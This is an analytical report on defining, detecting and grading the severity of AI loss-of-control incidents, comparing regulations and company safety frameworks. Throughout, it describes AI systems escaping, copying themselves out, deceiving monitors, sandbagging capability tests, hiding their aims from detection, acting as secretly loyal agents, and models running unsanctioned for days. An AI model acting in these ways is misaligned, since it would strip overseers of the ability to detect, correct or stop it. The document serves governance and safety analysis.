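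Urgency explains the deadlines better than severity does, so they don't imply that an escaped copy is worse than a death. The authorities can do nothing for somebody who has already died, but they may still be able to contain a stolen or escaped model, and each day of delay makes that harder. A scale that combined severity and urgency in one number would hide this difference.

The table applies the three schemes to four invented cases.

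| Case | Perset and Aranda | California Legislature and Illinois General Assembly | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself out without deceiving anyone; the copy sits idle | Hazard, perhaps serious | Not reportable | Report within 5 days |
| Agents deceive their monitors; staff stop them before any damage | Hazard, perhaps serious | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Near miss, unless there was a serious cybersecurity breach |
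| A system out of control destroys $900 million of property; no injuries or deception | Serious incident | Not reportable | Report within 15 days |
| A system out of control breaks one person's arm | Incident | Reportable | Report within 15 days if the harm is serious |

### The case for counting early

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes one way that waiting for damage could mean acting too late. AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If such a system had aims its developers didn't intend and passed them on to its successors, the decisive event would be unsanctioned work that caused no disruption at the time, and any damage might come from a model that didn't yet exist.

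Early events are also more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose one in 200 rogue deployments leads to a disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster in the first 100 rogue deployments is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. A regulator who counted only disasters would probably have recorded nothing by then, despite 100 cases they could have learned from.

Criminal law offers a precedent, because some crimes do not require an injury. In most legal systems, someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses has committed a crime, and so has someone who drives at high speed through a crowd without hitting anyone. The first crime is an attempt, which generally requires intent to cause the harm. The second is a form of endangerment, which requires that the offender created a serious risk, usually recklessly.

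Endangerment is a better parallel for AI than attempt. To establish an attempt, an investigator would have to show what the system intended, and experts disagree about whether current systems have intentions in the relevant sense. Endangerment requires only a risk and someone responsible for it, who could be the developer. SB 53 contains elements of both. Its fourth kind of critical safety incident combines deception, which resembles an attempt, with an increase in risk. Its whistleblower protection is closer to endangerment because it covers employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

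The precedent from criminal law shows that societies can have good reason to step in before anybody is injured, but not that a near miss is as bad as an actual injury. Many legal systems punish an attempt less severely than the completed crime. Criminal law is also largely about blame, which a severity scale should leave out, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution might bear little blame for a rogue deployment that was still extremely dangerous.

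### The case against

One objection to counting unsanctioned operation as a harm before any damage occurs is that ordinary disobedience would then count as loss of control. The Code's broad definition faces the same objection. METR, which rates each agent incident in its catalogue for overreach and deceptiveness, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

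When rogue sessions are rare, most alarms can also be false, even with a good monitor. Imagine a company that runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are rogue. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. That makes about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Staff who investigate every alarm will be tempted to stop looking closely, and a company that halted work at each one would get little done.

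Better monitoring doesn't solve the separate problem of trivial overreach. For example, a bug might keep an agent running for an hour after its user closes the window. The agent would have no permission for that hour and nobody would know about it, so the event would meet, or nearly meet, METR's definition. An alarm would be correct, but the event would still be trivial. A risk framework that assigned catastrophic severity to everything meeting the definition would class this bug as a catastrophe.

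That objection rules out a single endpoint with a single severity, but an early endpoint can have a range of grades. An event can be recorded when unsanctioned operation begins and graded by how robust the deployment was and what it could plausibly have led to. The forgotten session would get the lowest grade, since closing the program would end it, and a deployment that survived a company's best efforts to stop it would get a high one even if it had done no damage. There would still be false alarms, but each would be less disruptive, because an entry at the bottom of the scale needn't stop anybody's work.

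### How could anyone record an undetected event?

If the endpoint is *undetected* operation, investigators can record an event only after someone discovers it, and then have to reconstruct what happened. The European Commission's text therefore asks developers for the start and end dates of a serious incident, or their best approximations. It also warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time developers learn of the incident, and concludes that they need to keep records before anything goes wrong.

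Reporting deadlines in California, Illinois and Europe all run from when somebody knows of or suspects an event, so they never apply to a rogue deployment that stays hidden. Public databases capture even less. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds events in the news, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. It would miss a deployment that a company discovered and kept quiet about, as well as those that nobody discovered.

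Counting only discovered cases also makes careful companies look worse. If two companies each have ten rogue deployments in a year, and one finds eight while the other finds two, the first appears to have four times as many. A regulator who penalised companies for the number they reported would give them a reason not to look for rogue deployments.

A company could estimate what it misses by planting harmless imitations and seeing how many its monitors catch. If they catch a share $d$ of the planted deployments and also find $k$ real ones, the estimated total is

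$$\hat{N} = \frac{k}{d}.$$

If monitors catch eight of ten planted deployments and find four real ones, the estimated total is five real deployments, with one still undiscovered. Finding none is harder to interpret. The chance that the monitors would miss three real deployments is under 1% if they catch each one independently with 80% probability, but 34% if that probability is 30%. In the second case, a clean record is only weak evidence that there are no real deployments.

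The method assumes that real deployments are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for the cases that matter most. A scheming system covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share, so, as Apollo Research points out, it is by definition trying to conceal its intentions. If such systems hide better than the planted ones do, the true total will tend to be higher than the estimate.

METR avoids this problem by assessing what agents could hide, which doesn't require catching any of them, but its assessment relies on the companies' cooperation. Any of the four could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the release of its information, and those that stayed could redact what they had shared. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

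## Why do company safety frameworks set thresholds by capability rather than by harm?

Companies that develop the most advanced models have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards a model needs before they train it further or release it. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical, and a model can reach either without having harmed anyone. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

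### OpenAI's deaths and dollars

OpenAI does give figures for harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The figures resemble California's. The word "including" means they are an example of severe harm and not necessarily the minimum.

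When it released this document, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 edition of that framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 300 people would be severe harm under the newer document but not under the older one. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

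Loss of control is one of four systemic risks in the newer document, so OpenAI has formally tied it to the same measures of harm, deaths and dollars, as biological weapons. The company's definition combines the European wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's wording about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An analyst could count the victims of those crimes. But the crimes don't appear in the tiers, the levels of capability that OpenAI uses to decide how dangerous a model is. The table summarises the upper two tiers for three of the four risks.

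| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological one without people |
| Cyber offence | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without people |
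| Loss of control | Does sustained work at the level of a human expert and reliably evades detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out evasion of human control |

All of these tiers describe capabilities, and none specifies a number of casualties. They differ in how much of the path to harm they cover. A biological tier describes help with making a weapon, after which somebody still has to make it and use it. The highest loss-of-control tier describes a model that could escape notice, but none of the steps from there to harm.

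OpenAI says it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from loss of control, as it does for weapons and cyberattacks, but its tiers include neither estimate. It calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

### What the European Code requires

The tiers exist partly because the European Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of its four specified risks. Developers must define these tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may add propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable metrics, but these are optional, so a developer can comply without stating how many people might die.

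The requirement to define a tier not yet reached makes sense as a warning system, because a developer must describe the next dangerous level before a model reaches it. However, the developer doesn't have to explain how much worse that level would be. The Code permits tiers with or without risk estimates. OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate such estimates, but it describes its loss-of-control tiers only by a model's autonomy, ability to deceive and potential for unauthorised action.

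### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

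The category in Anthropic's policy closest to autonomy is AI research and development. Anthropic split it into two thresholds in 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. The 2026 rewrite of the policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

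In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity can speed up progress by much less. For example, if a project takes four weeks of programming and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run, using AI to make the programmers twice as productive shortens it from ten weeks to eight, which is only 25% faster.

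So the trigger is a rate of technical progress. Anthropic's biological and chemical threshold, by contrast, concerns the production of novel weapons, and in May 2026 the company revised it "to better track the threat model of concern". Such a revision requires a fairly definite idea of the harm. The April clarification of the research threshold specified what had to double but not what harm would result.

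Anthropic considers harm at a later stage. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The word "low" combines a judgement of severity with one of likelihood. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had raised one such rating from "very low" to "low" after cyber incidents involving its own models. Readers can tell that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether it expected worse outcomes or more frequent ones.

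### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In their survey of company policies, Chin and colleagues describe three other companies that name loss of control or something close to it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addresses misaligned models that could undermine human control. This is an outcome of a sort, but it is the loss of control itself rather than any damage that might follow.

Meta's 2026 framework focuses on how the company might fail to understand and oversee its systems. Its examples of capabilities that would contribute to such a failure include autonomous AI research, a model's awareness that it is being tested or monitored, and a tendency to behave differently when monitored, which concerns what a model does as much as what it can do.

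xAI departs furthest from the usual pattern. Its 2025 framework divides AI risk into malicious use and loss of control, and for loss of control the company measures propensities, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This at least addresses whether a model would misbehave and not just whether it could. But a rate of deception in a test is no closer to a number of deaths than a capability is. A model might lie often about trivial things, or very rarely about something that matters enormously.

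### Why companies measure capability

The best reason to set thresholds by capability is that a company can test what a model can do before releasing it, and in some cases before finishing it, whereas harm shows up afterwards. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then required monitoring whenever anybody ran Astra with tools, and kept many workloads paused until they met stricter security standards. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A rule triggered only by $1 billion in actual damage would have given the company no reason to use that computing power in August.

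Capability tests also allow a cautious default. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model might do, because better tools and prompting can draw out more ability later. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. This default has no obvious equivalent for harm, because hardly anyone can rule out that a capable model will contribute to some disaster.

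Another reason is that nobody can calculate the casualties from loss of control as epidemiologists can for a pathogen. Stix and colleagues declined to estimate how likely any of the scenarios they collected were, or how likely a particular capability would be to lead to one.

The third reason is uncertainty about propensity. Researchers don't fully understand how training affects whether a model that could evade its monitors would ever try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach during research. Given this uncertainty, it is sensible to assume the worst about propensity and measure capability.

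Capability thresholds work less well for loss of control than for weapons. A chemistry test measures a model's chemistry ability fairly well as long as the model tries its best. But the upper loss-of-control tiers describe models that can hide what they are doing, and such a model might also hide that ability. The tests are therefore least reliable near the upper thresholds, which matter most. Even OpenAI's lowest tier includes models that may subtly underperform when instructed to.

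Anthropic has had difficulty judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even without deliberate concealment. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for later, more capable models instead of relying on the threshold alone.

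### Measuring intelligence directly

Companies may move still further from harm. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds for the whole industry, based largely on perplexity, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model reads $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes at position $i$, its perplexity is

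$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time.

Perplexity is attractive for setting thresholds because it is a continuous number. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity of 4 also doesn't show whether a model could make a weapon or deceive its monitors.

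OpenAI would add other evaluations, and it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other systems can detect unsafe behaviour. Monitorability bears on loss of control in a way perplexity doesn't, because nobody can correct the misbehaviour of a model they can't monitor. The proposal gives no harm figure for either measure.

### What a threshold leaves out

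A company that knows a model has crossed a threshold knows which safeguards to apply, but not how bad the harm would be if they failed. The tier numbers can easily mislead, because they only order models within a category. Tier 3 is the top level for both cyber offence and loss of control, but OpenAI's framework doesn't establish that the two are equally dangerous, or which the company should spend additional money on. A shared risk register would need to rank categories against each other, which the tier numbers can't do.

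Disputes about a threshold also tend to become disputes about wording. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said the model had not demonstrated this ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revived the argument in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reportedly operated on their own for days.

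The wording of a capability threshold determines whether a company has kept its promise. But people disputing that wording could agree on whether a model was autonomous and still not know whether the safeguards were preventing a nuisance or a catastrophe. Even a rough estimate of harm would give them a basis for debating how strong the safeguards should be.

In August OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In November OpenAI described changes including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and a safety review before each stage from research to public release. Safety cases could bring harm back into the framework, since developers can't argue that a model is safe enough without specifying which harms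 it is safe from.

### Tracing a threshold back to a harm

A defender of capability thresholds can reply that they were always stand-ins for harm. A speed limit doesn't mention deaths either, but it exists because fast driving kills people, and engineers have enough crash data to estimate how many. To make the same claim for AI, let $R(c)$ be the expected harm from a model with capability $c$ if the company adds no safeguards. The company chooses the most harm it will tolerate, $r$, and places the threshold $c^*$ where

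$$R(c^*) = r.$$

A threshold set this way would include a harm figure. Two thresholds set with the same $r$ would be equally serious, even if they described different capabilities.

For a biological threshold, an analyst can at least roughly estimate $R$. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack in a decade, a model's help raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 200 expected deaths over the decade. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be contentious, but it is clear what outcome is being estimated and what evidence would improve the estimate.

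Anthropic's research threshold is harder to connect to harm, but the company's earlier rules show the first link. Under those rules, if a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. So the concern was unintended aims passing from one generation of models to the next, as in Apollo Research's scenario, rather than fast research itself. If AI systems acted on such aims and nobody noticed in time, people could lose control of the later models, and harm might follow.

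Give the three middle steps some invented probabilities. There is a 10% chance that the systems have such aims, a 20% chance that they then act on them successfully, and a 50% chance that nobody notices in time. The chance of losing control is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.01,$$

or 1%. The remaining number is the harm if that happens. If it is 50 deaths, the expected toll is half a death. If it is the death of all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million. No test of how well a model does AI research will narrow that range, because the range comes from the last step and the test is about the first.

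A single capability can also lead to more than one harm. Doubling the pace of AI progress would matter even if every model were perfectly aligned, because models that help with biological weapons would arrive sooner and governments would have half as long to prepare. The research threshold therefore stands in for at least two harms, one of which, biological weapons, already has its own threshold.

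This evidence supports the reply for biological weapons but only partly for AI research. Misalignment would be more dangerous in a model that has reached the research threshold, so it is reasonable to require more safeguards there. But the threshold can't be used to score severity, which depends on the part of the path to harm that the threshold leaves out.

### A harm trigger in a draft law

Anthropic has also drafted a rule that sets its threshold by harm. The Bulgarian article *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души* reports that Politico obtained a confidential bill the company had shown to American lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could take strict measures against a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the figures in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developers'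 control.

This treats loss of control the same way as the two misuse risks, which none of the capability thresholds does. But it is hard to apply, because an official who wanted to stop an escaped model would have to show that mass casualties or enormous losses were imminent, and nobody knows how to estimate that for an escaped model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. None of the incidents that AI companies had disclosed that summer came near the figures in the bill.

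## Whose control has to be lost?

Anthropic's draft bill would apply to a model that escapes its developers' control. California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is wider and covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Safety Report's definition requires a system to be outside *anyone's* control. If a developer can't stop its model but somebody else can, control has been lost under California's wording but not under the Safety Report's. A definition of "loss of control" therefore needs to specify who had control and what they controlled.

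### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. They call whoever sets the goal the "entity", which may be a person, a company, a country or even a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Whatever the entity uses to reach the goal is its "system". A delivery company's system, for example, consists of trucks, drivers, schedules and bonus payments.

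An entity has to meet four requirements to be in control:

- It can set goals, and change them when circumstances change. A tourist who won't leave a blocked road to the airport fails at the second part.
- Its system has a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- The system has "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby for a wide and strong enough range of responses to cope with its surroundings. A heater that manages a normal winter but not a blizzard lacks it.
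- Any parts of the system that have goals of their own pursue them in ways that serve the goals of the whole.

Suppose one of the company's drivers steals his truck and everything in it. The company has lost control, because it no longer meets the fourth requirement. But the driver is in control, because he is achieving a goal he set himself. Control also depends on the level of the goal. When the *Titanic* sank, some passengers lost their luggage and any hope of arriving on time, but they still achieved the more important goals of staying alive and reaching America.

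Chin and colleagues express part of this as a function $f(g,s)$, which returns "yes" if $g$ is a plausible goal and the system $s$ can reliably achieve it. The entity can be made explicit too. If $S_e$ is the set of systems available to entity $e$, then $e$ is in control of $g$ when

$$f(g,s) = \text{yes for at least one } s \in S_e.$$

Control is lost when the answer changes from "yes" to "no" for a particular $e$ and $g$. The same event can leave the answer unchanged for another entity, or change it from "no" to "yes", as it did for the thieving driver.

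On this account, people can lose control even if an AI system does everything they ask. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. The people who had used the assistant then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. The users had become less able to reach a goal of their own, even though nobody had lost control of the assistant.

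The definition is so broad that almost any failure can qualify. Chin and colleagues accept that a person who misses a train and a government that loses an election have both lost control, and they let context determine what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean. An analyst therefore can't use the definition to decide which losses are worth recording, but can use it to identify the two details every record needs.

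### A ladder from the user to humanity

Chin and colleagues distinguish three scales: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. For AI incidents, it helps to divide the groups into the organisation that deploys a system, the developer that built it, and the state. The table shows the five resulting levels.

| Who loses control | What it looks like | Who could still recover it | Which definitions count it |
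|---|---|---|---|
| User | A coding agent ignores its user's instructions | The user, by closing the program; otherwise the deployer or developer | The Code and the U.S. Senate bill; California's law if there is a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss |
| Deploying organisation | A company's chatbot makes offers that company policy forbids | The organisation, by withdrawing the chatbot; otherwise the developer | The Code and the Senate bill; California's law on the same condition, if the organisation is a "user" |
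| Developer | A model runs where its developer can't correct or stop it | The owners of the computers, the police or a government | The Code and the Senate bill; California's law on the same condition |
| State | Officials can't override the systems that run essential services or the armed forces | Courts, loyal forces, allied countries or the public | None names the state, though the Code's wording could cover it |
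| Humanity | No person or institution can direct, correct or stop a system | Nobody, or somebody at extreme cost | The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, which count no lower rung; the Code |

An organisation can lose control while its customers benefit, as when Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount in 2022 that contradicted the airline's policy. Many organisations can also lose control together without anyone gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses access online, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms at once.

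When the control at issue is the developer's, the list of possible harms changes because the developer draws it up. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines losses as outcomes that AI developers and company executives regard as unacceptable. It lists losses of intellectual property, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over the company's internal infrastructure or code. A government using the same method would presumably start with its citizens' lives. On the developer's list, an outsider's death would count mainly as a legal problem or damage to the company's reputation.

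*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two ways states could lose control. A government might come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations without anyone planning it, or a small group might use advanced AI to stage a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's coup of September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him.

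The precedent also shows that "the state" is too vague a term for recording who lost control. Chile's elected government lost control to the army, which was part of the same state. In an AI takeover, by contrast, no part of the state need gain anything if the system acts on its own behalf.

Humanity is even harder to treat as a single entity, because it has no central authority to set its goals. Chin and colleagues argue that it can still act like one, and give the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Humanity would lose control most completely if it could no longer respond to shared problems in this way. Barrett and colleagues describe a version of this that Aguirre calls "control inversion", in which AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

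### When a thief has the model

Suppose a criminal gang steals the weights of an advanced model and runs a copy on its own computers. The developer can't correct or stop that copy and has therefore lost control of it. The gang now controls the copy, and may direct it just as reliably as the developer directed the model.

This isn't a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because somebody is in control. The Code is less clear, since its definition refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. California's reporting rules treat the two events separately, as shown in the list of reportable incidents in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

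Misuse seems the better category for the theft, because what happens next depends mostly on what the gang wants. With the same stolen file, one gang might extort money from hospitals while another tried to make a pathogen. But the category could change if the copy later stopped obeying the gang and nobody else could control it. The theft would then have been an early step towards a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. A record of the incident should therefore show who had control at each stage, not only that the developer lost it.

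### Disobeying the user but not the developer

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the logs of its actions, and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to preserve them. The user can't direct the agent, so the refusal would count as loss of control under a literal reading of the Code, and probably under the Senate bill too. Yet the refusal helps the developer keep control, because the logs let its staff see what the agent has been doing.

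The user may not have lost anything either, because they never had the power to delete the logs. Chin and colleagues mention an argument by Lee that people never had control of AI and so can't lose it. The argument fits this user, but it goes too far as a general claim, because developers do switch models off and retrain them.

The case would be different if the agent had always stopped when its user told it to, until a software update made it ignore the command. That user has lost control they once had. If the developer will fix the fault on request, the loss is probably minor. If the developer made the change deliberately and refuses to reverse it, the user has a more serious complaint, but about the company rather than a runaway AI.

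Giving users complete control wouldn't solve this. Chin and colleagues point out that when a delivery company gives its drivers more freedom, it gains flexibility but also gives them more ways to work against it. Similarly, a developer that let every user override its model's restrictions couldn't stop some of them from using the model to build weapons. A scale that treated each refusal as a small loss of control would penalise developers for restrictions that prevent misuse.

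### A system that serves a few people

In the next case, the AI is obedient, at least from the point of view of those giving the orders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI systems that are secretly loyal to one actor. Such a system might pretend to put the law and the good of society first while working for a small group. A few compromised systems could pass their loyalty on to an entire AI workforce. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially leaders who have replaced their employees with loyal systems.

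The members of the group still control their systems, so the case falls outside the Safety Report's definition. It also falls outside the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, because humans are in control. But everyone else may have lost a great deal. For example, if the group used the systems to take over a government, citizens could no longer remove their rulers or change the law. This is domination in Bales's sense, with humans dominating. Chin and colleagues note that a government can strengthen its own control at the expense of its people, and that AI may help it do so.

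A secretly loyal system might look just like a misaligned one to the developer's other employees, because it would also conceal its aims and resist attempts to change them. A test for hidden aims might detect either kind of system without revealing whether a person had put the aims there. Investigators might therefore have to report a loss of control before they could rule out misuse.

### Does a higher rung mean greater harm?

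The severity of a loss of control depends on how much relied on that control, not only on its rung of the ladder. Higher rungs do tend to involve more people and leave fewer who could help. A state that can't direct its armed forces, for example, is in far more trouble than a developer that can't stop a test model on its own servers. But a developer that can't stop a model running hospitals in three countries is in more trouble than a state that can't direct a tourist-information chatbot.

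The top rung, where humanity loses control, also covers cases of very different severity. An idle copy of an AI on an unknown server may be outside anyone's control, which puts it on this rung even though humanity can still do everything else it wants. The same rung includes unrecoverable losses, which Gruetzemacher expects to range in severity from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

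So the ladder measures scope. The other half of Chin and colleagues' account, the level of the goal, comes closer to measuring severity. They rank goals from operational (routine and short-term) through tactical and strategic to an entity's ideals. One loss can be worse than another on the same rung. A delivery company that loses one truck can send another and still deliver the goods, but it is worse off if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, because then it can't do the job it exists to do.

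An event can also reach a high rung of this ladder without touching the lower ones. In a coup by the leaders of an AI company, the state loses control while the developer keeps it. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses control, but its ordinary users notice nothing. Recording only the highest rung would leave this information out, so an analyst would do better to record who lost control, who gained it, and which of their goals were affected.

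### Is control by a few people worse?

One objection to grading loss of control at all is that some ways of keeping control are worse than some ways of losing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or even person, and lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the risks. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, but a dictator with an army of perfectly obedient machines would face no refusals, and better techniques for making AI obey would strengthen his position.

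A scale that measured only lost control over AI would give this dictator's army a score of zero and the idle copy a positive score, which is absurd as a ranking of harms. A defender of the scale can reply that the dictatorship belongs under misuse, where its score could be enormous. That is a good answer as long as somebody actually scores it there. Evaluators could easily miss the dictatorship if those responsible for misuse were looking for terrorists and hackers, while those responsible for loss of control were satisfied that the developer's leaders could still switch everything off.

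The comparison is less clear at the extremes. A dictator needs food and breathable air, so he has some reason to keep the planet habitable, whereas a system beyond anyone's control might have none. But a cruel ruler could deliberately make people suffer in ways that an indifferent system would not. The objection therefore doesn't establish that concentrated human control is worse than humanity's complete loss of control, though it does show that a scorer shouldn't lower an incident's score just because somebody is still in charge, without asking who that is and what they are using the system to do.

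## How should irreversibility count towards severity?

Once investigators know who has lost control of an AI system, they need to know whether those people can regain it. People often call the worst cases irreversible, which mixes up three questions: whether anyone can regain control, how long that takes, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

Lasting damage and a lasting loss of control can occur without each other, as the wiped database and the idle copy show. How long recovery takes matters separately. If a system wrongly stopped a million pensions for two years, people might regain control of it and the government might repay every pensioner, but some pensioners would have lost their homes while they waited.

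Published definitions tend to address only one of these questions. The Safety Report's "extremely costly or impossible" is about regaining control, while Perset and Aranda's "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure is about damage. Persistence, an axis in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, is mostly about how long the harm lasts. It's better to record the three answers separately, because progress on one may not bring progress on the others. For example, a firm can restore its data from a backup without knowing where the agent that wiped it is running.

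### The value of being able to change course

An irreversible event also removes later choices, and economists have a way to value those choices. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974) studied decisions such as whether to build on a forest. A government that preserves the forest this year can still build on it next year, but it can't get the forest back once it builds. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

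The same reasoning applies to losing control of an AI system. Suppose a faulty update leaves a port permanently under an AI system's management. For the first year, nobody can tell how good a manager it is. In the second year, it turns out to be either better than the human managers, which gains the port $100 million, or worse, which costs it $140 million. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected damage is

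$$0.5 \times 140 - 0.5 \times 100 = 20 \text{ million dollars}.$$

If the port's directors could still dismiss the system, they would wait a year, then keep it if it was good and dismiss it if it was bad. Their expected gain would be $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$ million dollars. Losing control left them with an expected loss of $20 million instead, so it cost the port $70 million, which is $50 million more than the expected damage.

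The other $50 million is the option value (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older concept). If $\theta$ is what the system turns out to be worth in the second year, and dismissing it is worth nothing either way, the option value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[\theta], 0).$$

The first term is what the directors can expect if they decide after learning $\theta$, and the second is the best they can do if they must decide beforehand. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the difference is never negative and doesn't depend on people disliking risk.

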